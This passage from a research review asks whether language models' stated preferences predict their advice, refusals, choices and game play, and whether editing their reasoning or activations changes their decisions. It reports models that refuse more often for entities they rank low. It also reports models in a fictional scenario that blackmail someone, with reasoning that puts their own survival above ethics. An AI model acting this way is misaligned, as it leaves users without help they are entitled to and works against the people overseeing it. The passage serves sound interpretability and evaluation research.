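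The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and this is harder to rule out. The harmful outcomes affected proposal quality within the same competition story, so the models did respond to what the sponsor would fund. But the researchers chose these outcomes because training had probably taught the models to avoid them. A model might therefore write a worse proposal after reading about a harmful project, whether or not it expected the project to be funded.

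Developers also train models to do good work for whoever asks, so a model may have preferences that don't affect the quality of its work. A translator who loves pandas may be as careful with a text about tax law as with one that raises money for pandas. Or the preferences may have been too slight to affect anything else, since a forced choice can make a trivial preference look strong.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Whichever applies, a fitted utility was a poor guide to how well these seven models would do a task. The researchers did not test the most capable models because of the cost.

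### Advice and refusals

Preferences have a clearer effect when the task is to recommend something. Slama, Souly and colleagues (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026) measured how five unnamed leading models ranked 72 entities that could receive donations. Two separate methods gave consistent rankings. The models then advised simulated users on where to donate, without being told to act on their own preferences. Some users had priorities that matched the model's preferences, and others had priorities that did not.

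All five models' recommendations correlated very strongly with their rankings. The models also refused more often when the request concerned an entity they ranked low. This is transfer to a similar task, since recommending a recipient is close to saying which one is better. The effect still matters to users, who don't know the model's ranking and may assume a refusal reflects a general policy.

The effects were much weaker when the preferred entity was unrelated to the content of the task. The researchers told the models that completing a task would bring donations to a particular entity, then gave them 9,427 yes-or-no reading questions. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, and one of these scored 88.9% for the least preferred and 89.5% for the most preferred. A third model was less accurate for entities it preferred, and the other two showed no clear relationship.

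The researchers also tested the models on longer tasks that allowed tool use and web search, including 16 cybersecurity challenges. Preferences had no detectable effect on these tasks. But the tests used only ten entities per model and five runs of each task per entity, so they could easily have missed a difference as small as the one on the reading questions.

Three of the models sometimes refused to answer the reading questions. One refused more often when an entity it ranked low stood to benefit (a correlation of 0.69), another refused more often for entities it ranked high (−0.54), and the third showed no significant pattern. The first model was also more likely to object that answering would be cheating when it ranked the entity low. The questions were the same whichever entity stood to benefit, so this objection probably wasn't the whole reason for refusing. Someone who read only the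 refusals could not discover the preference.

Slama and colleagues point out that their results are correlations. A model may have learned from its training text that people approve of some entities more than others, and this could shape both its ranking and its advice without one causing the other. A donor who relies on the advice faces the same bias whether or not the model's preferences cause it.

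### Choosing which task to do

Stated ratings can also predict which task a model picks. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models tended to give a high rating to explaining a piece of code and a low one to counting to a billion. Repeated ratings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.88.

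In separate sessions, the models saw two tasks, chose one and had to carry it out. They were more likely to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. When its choice changed, the two ratings did not differ significantly.

Ratings could still be a weak predictor of the choice between any two tasks. In the model where the link was weakest, the coefficient was just over 0.016. If that is the change in log-odds for each point of difference in rating, a task rated 12 points higher would be chosen about 55% of the time, and one rated 50 points higher about 69%.

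Ratings also correlated with the quality of the finished work, at 0.33 for ratings given beforehand and 0.41 for ratings given afterwards. Because the tasks differed, these correlations may not reflect motivation. A model that rates counting to a billion at 5 and then does it badly may have predicted that it would fail, and a rating given afterwards may reflect how well the work went. The writing competition, which showed no such effect on quality, is a better test of motivation because the task stayed the same and only the reward changed.

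Nahum and colleagues varied the reward in another experiment. When they promised $1,000 for completing one of the two tasks, the models were considerably more likely to choose it. But rewards and encouragement did not consistently improve the work, much as in the writing competition. Calling a task meaningless or futile made the work worse, though the futility version included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less. All five models are now old, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

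### Choosing with earlier ratings in view

The motivation ratings came from separate sessions, so the models couldn't read them when they chose. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, included a condition in which models could read their ratings while choosing. The models in this study rated how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy), and chose between sure amounts and gambles with two equally likely outcomes. Marks and Vollberg don't claim that the models feel anything, but such a rating is a stated utility for an amount of money.

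Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano answered in three conditions. In the first, each question came in a separate prompt. In the second, each prompt began with a record of the model's earlier answers. In the third, one prompt listed all the outcomes to rate, and another listed all the gambles.

The ratings depended heavily on the prompt format. For a win of *x* pounds, Kimi's ratings roughly followed 18.4 × *x*^0.20 with separate prompts and 4.6 × *x*^0.96 with a single list. The rating for winning £12 was therefore only about 1.6 times the rating for winning £1 with separate prompts, but almost 11 times with a single list.

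Suppose a program used these ratings to choose between a certain £1 and an even chance of £12 or nothing. With the ratings from separate prompts, the certain £1 is worth 18.4 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 30.2 = 15.1, so the program takes the £1. With the ratings from the list, the values are 4.6 and 25.0, so it takes the gamble. Kimi took the gamble at least 94% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected payoff, even when it answered each question separately, so its separate ratings would have been a bad guide to its choices.

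To test whether the ratings influenced the choices, Marks and Vollberg compared two ways of predicting the choices. In the first, they valued each outcome using a curve fitted to the model's ratings. In the second, they calculated the value from the amount of money alone, allowing for a weaker response to larger amounts and extra weight on losses.

Only the condition with a record can show an influence of the written ratings, because without the record the model doesn't have them in its input when it chooses. With the record, it can use its earlier rating of a £10 loss, for example. The record in the gambling study also included earlier choices, which the model could have copied instead. A second study, which used percentage changes in a share price, kept only the ratings in the record, so it is a cleaner test. The table shows how many choices each method predicted correctly when the model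 had the record.

| Model and study | Using the model's ratings | Using money directly |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, gambles | 86.3% | 75.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, shares | 91.9% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5 nano, gambles | 70.6% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 nano, shares | 92.5% | 99.0% |

Marks and Vollberg call the test inconclusive. The ratings were clearly the worse predictor for GPT-5 nano and the better one for Kimi, although the difference for Kimi in the share study could be due to chance. The method also gave the ratings an advantage, because Marks and Vollberg fitted a separate rating curve to each of 30 runs but a single money curve to all of them. When they fitted the money curve to each run as well, it predicted better than the ratings in both studies, by a small margin for Kimi and a large one for GPT-5 nano.

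The record did seem to change Kimi's choices, though. In the share study, a rule that values money directly predicted 99.9% of its choices without a record and 89.1% with one, whereas GPT-5 nano's figure hardly changed. Either the ratings influenced Kimi or the longer prompt made it less consistent. Putting false ratings into the record would help distinguish these explanations, since Kimi's choices should follow the false ratings if it uses them.

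### Choice tests and games

Economists have standard tests of how much a person cares about others, such as a series of choices between ways of dividing money. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, checked whether 15 such tests predict how three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) play games.

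In each game, the model played up to five rounds against a scripted partner whose strategy the researchers explained to it. In one game, the players could contribute to a common fund. In another, they had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, and in the third, they drew on a resource that could run out. Their choices also affected an environmental score, which earned them nothing.

The researchers described preferences in both settings with the same formula. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the utility of an outcome is

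*m* × [(1 − *a*) × *X* + *a* × *Y*] − *e* × |*X* − *Y*| + *g* × *E*,

where *X* is the model's own payoff, *Y* is the partner's payoff and *E* is the environmental score. The weights *m*, *e* and *g* show how much the model cares about money, inequality and the environment. The altruism weight *a* is the share of its concern for money that goes to the partner. The fitting also allowed for mistakes and short-sighted planning, so that a blunder would not automatically count as selfishness.

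In the choice tests, all three models put about as much weight on the partner's money as on their own (*a* was about one half). In every game, *a* was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also high in the tests and much lower in the games.

This difference can reverse a decision. Suppose a token put into the common fund returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner, so the model loses 0.4 tokens by contributing one. If *a* is 0.5, and we ignore inequality and the environment, the change in utility is proportional to 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the model should contribute. If *a* is zero, the change is −0.4 and the model should keep the token.

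The models earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted even in the last round of a game, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning doesn't explain the gap. The gap was largest for Muse and Qwen in the common-fund game, where they kept their own payoffs high and left the partner with little. The other two games show less about altruism, because a selfish player also gains by avoiding a shared loss or a depleted resource.

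The wording of the games may explain part of the gap. Describing a game in terms of rounds and payoffs could prompt a model to play to win. Similarly, models in Cook and colleagues' study became less generous when a sharing game was disguised as a currency trade. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so they can't tell how much of the gap is due to wording.

Explicit instructions carried over better than the models' default preferences. The researchers wrote prompts describing particular priorities and compared these with the weights they estimated. Models instructed to care only about their own payoff had an average *a* of 0.05 in the games and 0.01 in the choice tests. Those instructed to care only about the partner's payoff averaged 0.93 and 0.96. Models followed finer distinctions less reliably. In the games, prompts intended to give money a weight of one third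 or one half both produced estimates of almost 0.5. Results also varied between games. When models were instructed to care only about the environment, its estimated weight was 0.99 in the shared-loss game but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

With these instructions in place, the formula fitted to one game usually predicted the model's choices in a second game at least as accurately as assuming that the model pursued its instructed priorities perfectly. This is probably partly because the instructions were the same in every game. The partners were also scripted and their strategies known, so the predictions may not hold in a real negotiation.

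### Which uses need transfer

A program that picks a flight from a model's ratings doesn't need those preferences to affect how the model behaves in other tasks. The program makes the choice, so it doesn't matter whether the model would write a better essay if the reward were a direct flight rather than one with two stops.

Whether stated preferences carry over to other tasks matters when someone uses a model's utility estimates to predict its behaviour. The evidence that they carry over to recommendations is fairly good, since all five models in the donation study gave advice in line with their rankings. A charity that a model ranks near the bottom therefore has reason to worry about what the model tells donors.

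To predict how an agent will bargain or share resources on someone's behalf, stated preferences must carry over to tasks less like the questions used to elicit them, and the choice tests did not show that they do. The agent's owner would learn more by watching it play a game similar to the intended task, and should state the priorities in the prompt instead of relying on the generosity the agent shows in a questionnaire.

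Safety arguments also depend on whether stated preferences carry over to other tasks. GPT-4o's apparent willingness to trade several American lives for one Japanese life is worrying mainly because the model might act on it. The writing competition provides some evidence that such a ranking won't lower the quality of a model's work, at least for the seven models tested, but no evidence about advice, where the donation study found the strongest effects. A model could write equally good grant proposals for every country and still steer donors towards the countries it ranks highest.

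## What happens when the written reasoning is changed

If a model's ratings determine its choice, changing the ratings should change the choice. Suppose a model rates flight A at 80 and flight B at 65, then recommends A. Researchers could stop the model right after the second rating, swap the two numbers, and let it continue. The model should now recommend B if it chooses by its ratings, but it may well still recommend A if it had already chosen A and wrote the ratings to match.

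Nobody appears to have published a test of what happens when utilities that a model wrote itself are changed. Researchers have altered other written reasoning, including marking rubrics, calculations and an agent's plans. These experiments are only indirect evidence about utilities, but they show how much models rely on what they have written and how easily such tests can mislead.

### How a number swap would work

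Because a model's output is partly random, researchers would have to restart it many times from the same point, sometimes with the original ratings and sometimes with the swapped ones. If the model recommends flight B in 5% of runs with the original ratings and 70% with the swapped ones, the swap raises that share by 65 percentage points.

Changing one rating in steps would reveal more than a single swap. With A at 80, researchers could set B to 65, 75, 79, 81 and 90. A model that picks the highest rating should switch from A to B between 79 and 81. If its choice shifts gradually across the whole range, the model is treating the rating more like one piece of evidence to weigh against the flight's description.

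Some edits shouldn't change the recommendation, such as writing 80 as 80.0 or adding five points to both ratings. If they do, the model is reacting to the edit itself and not to the values. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) includes harmless edits of this kind in a test on arithmetic problems. Another useful test changes one rating by too little to alter which option is rated highest. Lowering A from 80 to 70 leaves it ahead of B, so a model that often switches to B after this edit isn't simply choosing the highest rating. It may be treating 70 as a sign of doubt about A.

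The model may also correct the changed rating. After the swap, it might write that flight A should be rated higher, restore the 80, and recommend A. This differs from ignoring the rating, so researchers should count such runs separately. They could also ask for the choice immediately after the edit, before the model can correct the rating, and compare it with the choice the model makes after it continues reasoning.

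Numbers can influence a model even when they shouldn't. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests this with models that grade answers from 0 to 5. Some prompts include an earlier grade, which the researchers picked at random between 0 and 3.99. They conclude that such grades compromise the model's independence. A swapped rating could influence a choice in the same way. One way to check is to present the same number as something irrelevant, such as a seat number, and see whether it has a similar effect.

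A swap can also make an option less likely without changing the model's choice. *LIFT* (2025) describes a measure that picks this up. Researchers edit one step, let the model write the rest again, and calculate

score = log *P*(original answer, given the original reasoning) − log *P*(original answer, given the new reasoning).

If the probability of recommending A falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If the model repairs the edit, the score is close to zero.

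Even a large effect would need careful interpretation. In an ordinary reply, the ratings and the model's general impression of the flights usually favour the same option, and either might be enough to produce the recommendation. Swapping the ratings makes the two conflict, so the result shows which has more influence when they disagree, but may not show which produces the recommendation when they agree.

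### Edited rubrics

The closest published experiment is in *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), which had 12 open models grade chemistry answers. For each answer, the model filled in a rubric of six to eight true-or-false items worth different numbers of points, then wrote a grade that should follow from the rubric. If three items worth 3, 2 and 3 points are all true, the grade should be 8. When the researchers change the second item to false and ask again, the grade should be 6.

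Similar tests covered other tasks. In fact-checking, the model answered yes-or-no questions about a claim before giving a verdict. In another task, it traced a short program line by line before predicting the output. The table shows how often the three largest models' final answers matched the written steps, before and after those steps were edited.

| Model | Grading | Fact-checking | Program output |
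|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 85%, then 86% | 85%, then 60% | 66%, then 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70%, then 77% | 81%, then 74% | 60%, then 47% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83%, then 83% | 45%, then 12% | 74%, then 17% |

Somov and colleagues conclude that models look consistent with their own written steps but often fail to update when the steps change. That is true of the programs and, for the two Qwen models, of the fact-checking, but not of the grading, where these models followed the edited rubric at least as often as their own. The researchers do report a drop for grading, but their main measure counts a case only if the grade matches the rubric both before and after the edit. A model that passes each test about 85% of the time would pass both only 73% of the time if its failures were independent. Qwen3 32B passed both 75% of the time, so ordinary addition errors are enough to explain the drop.

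The difference between the tasks probably comes from whether the model needs the written steps. Without a list of sub-questions, the models still got 82% of the fact-checking verdicts right on average, so they could ignore an edited list and judge the claim directly. They averaged only 27% on chemistry grades without the written steps. Choosing between two flights looks more like fact-checking, because a model can pick one straight from the descriptions. However, an edited program trace is false, and a model that ignores it gets the right output, whereas no fact about a flight makes one particular rating correct. There is therefore less reason for a model to reject an edited rating.

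The models also followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. This is discouraging for a user who hopes to fix a bad recommendation by correcting a rating. But the researchers could only correct steps that the model had got wrong, and those cases were probably harder. They also turned off written reasoning where a model offered it, so a newer reasoning model might follow edits more closely. Most of the inconsistency disappeared when an outside program computed the answer from the steps.

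### The True-Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how each sentence, or step, in a model's reasoning affects its answer. They have since revised the study to include models from 2026. To alter a step, they shift its numbers up or down by a random amount between 1 and 3, or delete the step if it contains no numbers. They then cut off the reasoning after that step, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability it assigns to its original answer.

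They do this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered. The *True-Thinking Score* of a step is the average of the two effects, ignoring their signs:

score = ½ × ( |*P*₁(original step) − *P*₁(altered step)| + |*P*₀(original step) − *P*₀(altered step)| ),

where *P*₁ is the probability of the original answer when the earlier steps are intact, and *P*₀ is its probability when they are altered. The first difference shows whether the model needs the step when everything before it is in order. The second shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are unreliable.

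If altering a step lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.96 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they are not, the score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The step makes little difference when the earlier steps are intact, but it still carries information that the model can use.

Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if altering it barely changes the final answer. Their cutoff is 0.005, which means that the two differences add up to no more than one percentage point. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B fell below this cutoff. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had the lowest share, at nearly 30%. In one example, a smaller Nemotron model simplified an expression to cot *x* and then checked the result. Changing several numbers in the check, including a 1 to a 4, moved the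 probability of the answer by less than a hundred-billionth.

### Unused or merely redundant

A low score doesn't always mean that the model ignored the step. If two steps each establish that the answer is 12, altering one leaves the other in place. The second half of the formula is meant to detect this redundancy by disrupting the earlier steps too. But it can't detect redundancy when the model solves the problem directly from the question. In that case, the model may have processed the step but gained no new information from it.

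Another problem is that a model forced to answer early in a long solution may have almost no chance of giving the final answer, whether or not the step being tested is intact. A sentence that sets up the right equation could then score close to zero even though everything afterwards depends on it. This could partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average.

The researchers also deleted steps. Nemotron 3 Super kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but quickly lost accuracy when they deleted high-scoring ones. So the low-scoring steps are not just backups for one another, since deleting them together should then have reduced accuracy much more. This doesn't show that the model could have reached the remaining steps without writing the deleted ones. A training experiment with the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano is better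 evidence of that. After they trained it on 300 shortened solutions, the average length of its reasoning on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens (words or parts of words), and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

In some cases the model clearly failed to use a step. The researchers gave models reasoning with errors in the early steps, followed by a correct check that would have exposed them, and looked at cases in which the model still gave the wrong answer. Only the check contained the correct result, so it wasn't redundant. The researchers could make the model adopt that result in up to about 51% of these cases by adding a direction to its internal activity.

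The percentages for mathematics don't apply to utilities. A competition problem has one answer, which the model can often work out again if a step looks wrong. A rating of 80 for a flight can't be worked out again this way, so a model might follow an altered rating more readily than an altered sum. It might also follow the rating less readily, if its choice depends on an overall impression formed before it wrote any numbers. Zhao and colleagues found a similar spread of scores on questions about everyday knowledge, where another model rewrote the steps in words, but those questions also have right answers.

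Edits to utilities would also have to be large enough to change which option is rated highest. If a model rates two flights at 80 and 65 and always picks the higher one, an offset of 3 never alters its choice. Both ratings would score close to zero and look decorative, although they completely determine the decision.

### Changing an agent's reasoning

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to an ordinary decision. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a small grid drawn in text. At each step, it reasoned in writing before moving left, right, up or down.

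The researchers trained a program to estimate where the model "believed" it was from its internal activity. They estimated how much the model valued each position from the moves it made. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value, according to these estimates, the model loses by not making the best move. In their illustrative example, moving up has an expected value of 3.95 and moving right has 2.47, so a model that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

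The average gap fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 after reasoning, which suggests that reasoning brings the model's moves closer to its beliefs and values. These figures are rough because the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of new moves without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with 25% for picking one of the four directions at random. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the fall could come from the fitting.

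Changing the written reasoning gives more direct evidence. In 396 trials, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move, then made the model choose immediately. On average, the move that matched the inserted reasoning had a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they used, while the model's original move for that prompt had a probability of only 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

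This shows that the text can override the prompt, but not which part of the text does so. The transplanted reasoning may describe a different position on the grid, and the model may take that position to be its own. In that case the model would be wrong about where it is, and its choice wouldn't show that it weighs the moves according to what it has written about them.

In another test, the researchers added one sentence to the model's unfinished reasoning, claiming that a second look at the grid showed that the correct move was the one the model currently ranked second. The table shows how often the model switched to that move, depending on how strongly it had favoured the move it eventually made.

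| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect. A sentence supporting the move the model already favoured raised that move's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989.

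These effects are probably much larger than those of a swapped rating. The added sentence named the answer, and the model had to answer immediately afterwards, so it only had to repeat the last move mentioned. If flight B's rating changes from 65 to 85, the model still has to compare the ratings and base its choice on them. The supporting sentence does suggest that ratings could matter without changing any choice, because a high rating for the current favourite might make the model more confident in it.

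Okcu and colleagues also tried to redirect the model by changing its internal activity, with much less success. From the activity during the last 12 tokens of reasoning, they could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the activity for all 12 tokens with activity from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at best. The comparison with the text edits isn't quite fair, because replacing activity at one layer for 12 tokens leaves all the written reasoning in place for the model to use. But the results do show that information can be found inside a model without revealing what controls its choice.

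### When the choice is settled

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at up to 80 points in each piece of reasoning and made it choose a move. They recorded the point after which its preferred move never changed. Across 1,276 decisions, this point came a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the model typically wrote another 524 tokens after it. In decisions where the model clearly settled on a move in its text, its preference almost always stabilized first, by a median of 523 tokens.

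A number written late in the reasoning may therefore not explain the choice. If a model reasons about two flights for 2,000 tokens before rating them, and settles as early as it does on the grid, its preference will usually have been stable for about 1,000 tokens by the time it writes a rating. Asking for ratings before any discussion of the options would at least prevent the preference from settling during the discussion and before the rating, though a model can also favour one option before it writes anything.

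Numbers written after a model has formed a preference can still affect its decision. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95, adding one sentence usually led it to choose a different move. A preference that stays the same when the reasoning is left unchanged may therefore still depend on the text that follows. Suppose a model has favoured flight A throughout and then rates it at 80. The rating didn't create the preference, but changing it to 50 might still lead the model to recommend flight B.

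The timing also depends on the task. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3 8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to join in, and they tried to predict its decision from its internal activity. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, their predictions were barely better than predictions from the conversation alone, but at the end they were almost perfect. The two studies measured different things, since a model that has to choose early may give an answer that can't yet be predicted from its internal activity. In the grid, too, the median was later for longer reasoning (60% for the longest quarter of cases, 32% for the shortest).

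The model rarely corrected a mistake about the grid when it changed its preferred move. As it reasoned, the researchers asked it six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. Across 682 changes of preferred move, the accuracy of any of the six answers changed in only 14 cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers were correct throughout, so correct stated beliefs did not guarantee a good choice. Some changes of plan don't require new facts about the next square, because the model may have compared two routes further ahead.

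### Edits that the model would not have written

In the grid experiment, one handwritten sentence usually changed the choice, but *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that handwritten sentences had almost no effect. It used two fictional scenarios, one in which a model can blackmail someone by threatening to reveal an affair and one in which it can expose wrongdoing. The researchers edited the model's reasoning by inserting sentences that might discourage either action, such as ones expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns.

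Sentences written by the researchers, by other models, or by the same model in a different run barely changed how often the models went through with the blackmail. The researchers then had the model continue many times from the point of the edit and kept a continuation that expressed the intended idea. These *resampled* sentences had much larger effects, and for some ideas they eliminated blackmail entirely.

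These results probably conflict with the grid experiment mainly because these models could continue reasoning after the edit, whereas GPT-OSS had to answer at once. In the blackmail scenario, 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of resampled ones changed the plan in the text right around the insertion, but the models then often returned to their original course. Measuring the choice right after an edit can therefore overstate the text's influence in normal use, while measuring it at the end can miss an effect that the model later undid.

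The larger effect of resampled sentences may come partly from content other than the intended idea. The researchers selected sentences for similarity of meaning, and a sentence that expresses doubt in the model's own words may also contain the start of a different plan. A handwritten sentence about doubt would lack that content.

This problem is easier to avoid when the edit changes only a number. A model's next words depend only on the text so far, so it makes no difference whether the model or a researcher wrote a rating of 70. If a model restarted just before the rating sometimes writes 70 and sometimes 85, then changing 85 to 70 produces a text the model could have written, but changing 85 to 5 does not. Researchers could collect the ratings the model writes over many restarts and use only those as replacements. This won't work when one flight is clearly better, because the model may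 never rate it below the other.

Macar and colleagues also removed a sentence, let the model continue, and removed the same idea again whenever it reappeared. The number of removals needed is the sentence's *resilience*. Sentences about self-preservation, such as the claim that the model's survival outweighs ethics, disappeared after one to four removals. Eliminating them hardly changed the outcome, whereas eliminating sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. This suggests that the model's stated concern for its survival did not produce the blackmail.

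The same procedure would work for swapping numbers. If a model keeps restoring flight A's rating of 80 after researchers change it several times, something other than the written number is causing it to do so, probably the description of the flight. Researchers could then compare the choices in runs where the old rating never returned.

A number can affect a choice and still be misleading about the reasons for it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and moved parts of it into prompts with no hint. The more of this reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Some increase was inevitable because the reasoning ended at that answer, but the increase was usually gradual rather than a jump at one sentence.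 The hint had influenced the answer through text that never mentioned it. Similarly, a hotel's position in a list might raise the rating a model gives it, and that rating might then lead the model to recommend the hotel.

### Deleting the reasoning

Deleting part of a model's reasoning can make the reasoning look more important than it is. When Mendi and Bent cut Qwen3 8B's reasoning in half, 27.7% of its decisions about joining the conversation changed. This looks like strong dependence on the missing half, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions (40.3%).

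The model had a strong tendency to speak, which any disturbance could trigger. Without written reasoning, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned normally. Nearly all the changes after an edit were towards speaking. Much of the 27.7% therefore reflects the broken format rather than the loss of particular arguments.

Mendi and Bent use the 12.6-percentage-point difference between the two figures to estimate how much the content matters. The difference is reasonable evidence that the content has some influence, since half of the real reasoning preserved more decisions than filler did. But it measures what the first half contributed, so it isn't a corrected figure for the half they deleted.

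Deleting the ratings could have a similar effect in a test on utilities. Without two ratings to compare, a model might recommend the first flight in the list by default. Giving both flights the same rating would remove the information but keep the format. Researchers would still need to compare the result with the model's usual order bias, because a tie also makes a model more likely to choose by position.

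Mendi and Bent report another problem with scores based on the answer's probability, including the kind Zhao and colleagues use. When the answer is a single word, such as a decision to speak, its probability can be close to 1 whether the reasoning is present, absent or corrupted. Every step then scores about zero, so the score can't distinguish reasoning that matters from reasoning that doesn't. The same problem probably arises when a model recommends one of two named flights, especially if one is much better.

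### Leaving out some of the trials

The result of an editing experiment also depends on which trials researchers count. Some studies keep only the problems the model originally answered correctly. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems, and responds properly to an edit in 30 of the 50 it solved and 20 of the 50 it didn't. Its rate of proper responses is 50% overall but 60% among the solved problems.

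Pan and Pan show that this gap always equals

Cov(*A*, *C*) / *P*(*C* = 1),

where *C* is 1 if the original answer was correct and *A* is 1 if the model responded properly to the edit. The numerator is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to occur together. In the example, both occur in 30% of cases, so the covariance is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05. Dividing by 0.50 gives the gap of 0.10.

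Researchers tested four models on arithmetic problems with several linked steps. GLM-5.3 responded properly to 50.7% of the edits across all 1,000 problems and to 58.1% among those it had solved, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. The other three models also had positive gaps, though two of those could be due to chance. For GLM-5.3, problems with fewer operations accounted for about 43% of the gap. The researchers edited the problem, not the model's reasoning, so the results partly reflect how well each model does arithmetic. They also counted missing answers as failures, which made the gaps larger.

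Trials can't be selected by whether the model chose the correct flight, because there is no correct flight, but a number-swap study could make the same mistake in other ways. Keeping only the trials in which the model first chose its highest-rated option would favour cases in which the ratings mattered. Dropping the trials in which the model restored the original ratings could distort the result even more. Suppose that in 100 trials the model follows the swapped ratings 40 times, keeps its original choice without comment 20 times, and restores the original ratings 40 times. The model follows the swap in 40% of trials, but dropping those in which it restored the ratings would raise the figure to 67%.

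## What happens when internal activity is changed

Swapping two written ratings tests whether the numbers in the text affect the choice. If the choice stays the same, the ratings may still accurately reflect something inside the model that determines the choice. To test this, researchers have to change the model's internal activity instead of its text.

### Three possible causal structures

Suppose again that a model rates flight A at 80 and flight B at 65, then recommends A. The ratings may cause the recommendation, or an internal valuation of the flights may produce both. The model may also settle on A first and then write ratings that fit. Three experiments would distinguish these explanations.

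| Causal structure | Swap the written ratings | Raise B's internal value, but keep the original ratings in the text | Push the model towards B before it writes the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings cause the choice | Choice changes | Choice stays | Ratings stay |
| Shared internal valuation | Choice stays | Choice changes | Ratings stay |
| Ratings written to fit the choice | Choice stays | Choice changes | Ratings change |

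The last experiment is the hardest, because it has to change the choice without changing the valuation. A real model could also combine the structures. For example, an internal valuation could affect the choice both directly and through the written ratings.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's description of its internal state as *grounded* if the description would change when the state changed, and notes that even an accurate description may not be grounded. For example, training text that often praises direct flights could lead a model to write that it prefers them. This would be accurate if the model does choose direct flights, but it would not be grounded if whatever drives those choices had no effect on what the model wrote.

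### How steering works

At each layer of its network, a model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*. *Activation steering* changes these numbers while the model runs:

1. Run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as questions it is sure about and questions it is unsure about, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a *direction*.
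3. Add a multiple of this direction to the activations on new prompts, and compare the output with that of an unsteered run.

If there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) in sure cases and (1, 2) in unsure cases, the direction would be the difference, (2, −1). Adding half of it to activations of (4, 4) gives (5, 3.5). Adding a random direction of the same size is a useful control and should have no particular effect.

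Researchers also use *linear probes*, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the activations. The weights form a direction too, which researchers can use for steering. But a probe alone shows only that the activations contain information about the quantity.

### Steering confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence controls a model's decision to answer a question or abstain. The models answered factual questions without any reasoning, by writing a digit from 1 to 4, or 5 to abstain. The paper measures confidence as the probability the model assigns to a digit, adjusted for calibration, not as a number the model writes.

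To build the direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers took questions that it had answered correctly and calculated a margin for each:

margin = confidence in the best answer − confidence in abstaining.

The experiment used 25 high-margin questions and 25 low-margin ones, balanced so that neither set favoured a particular digit. Confidence in the answer averaged 0.64 in the first set and 0.29 in the second, while confidence in abstaining averaged 0.12 and 0.27. The direction was the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last token before the answer.

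The researchers then steered Gemma on 500 other questions. It abstained on 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. From the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence one, accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, but it answered so many more that the share of all questions it got wrong rose from about 14% to 43%.

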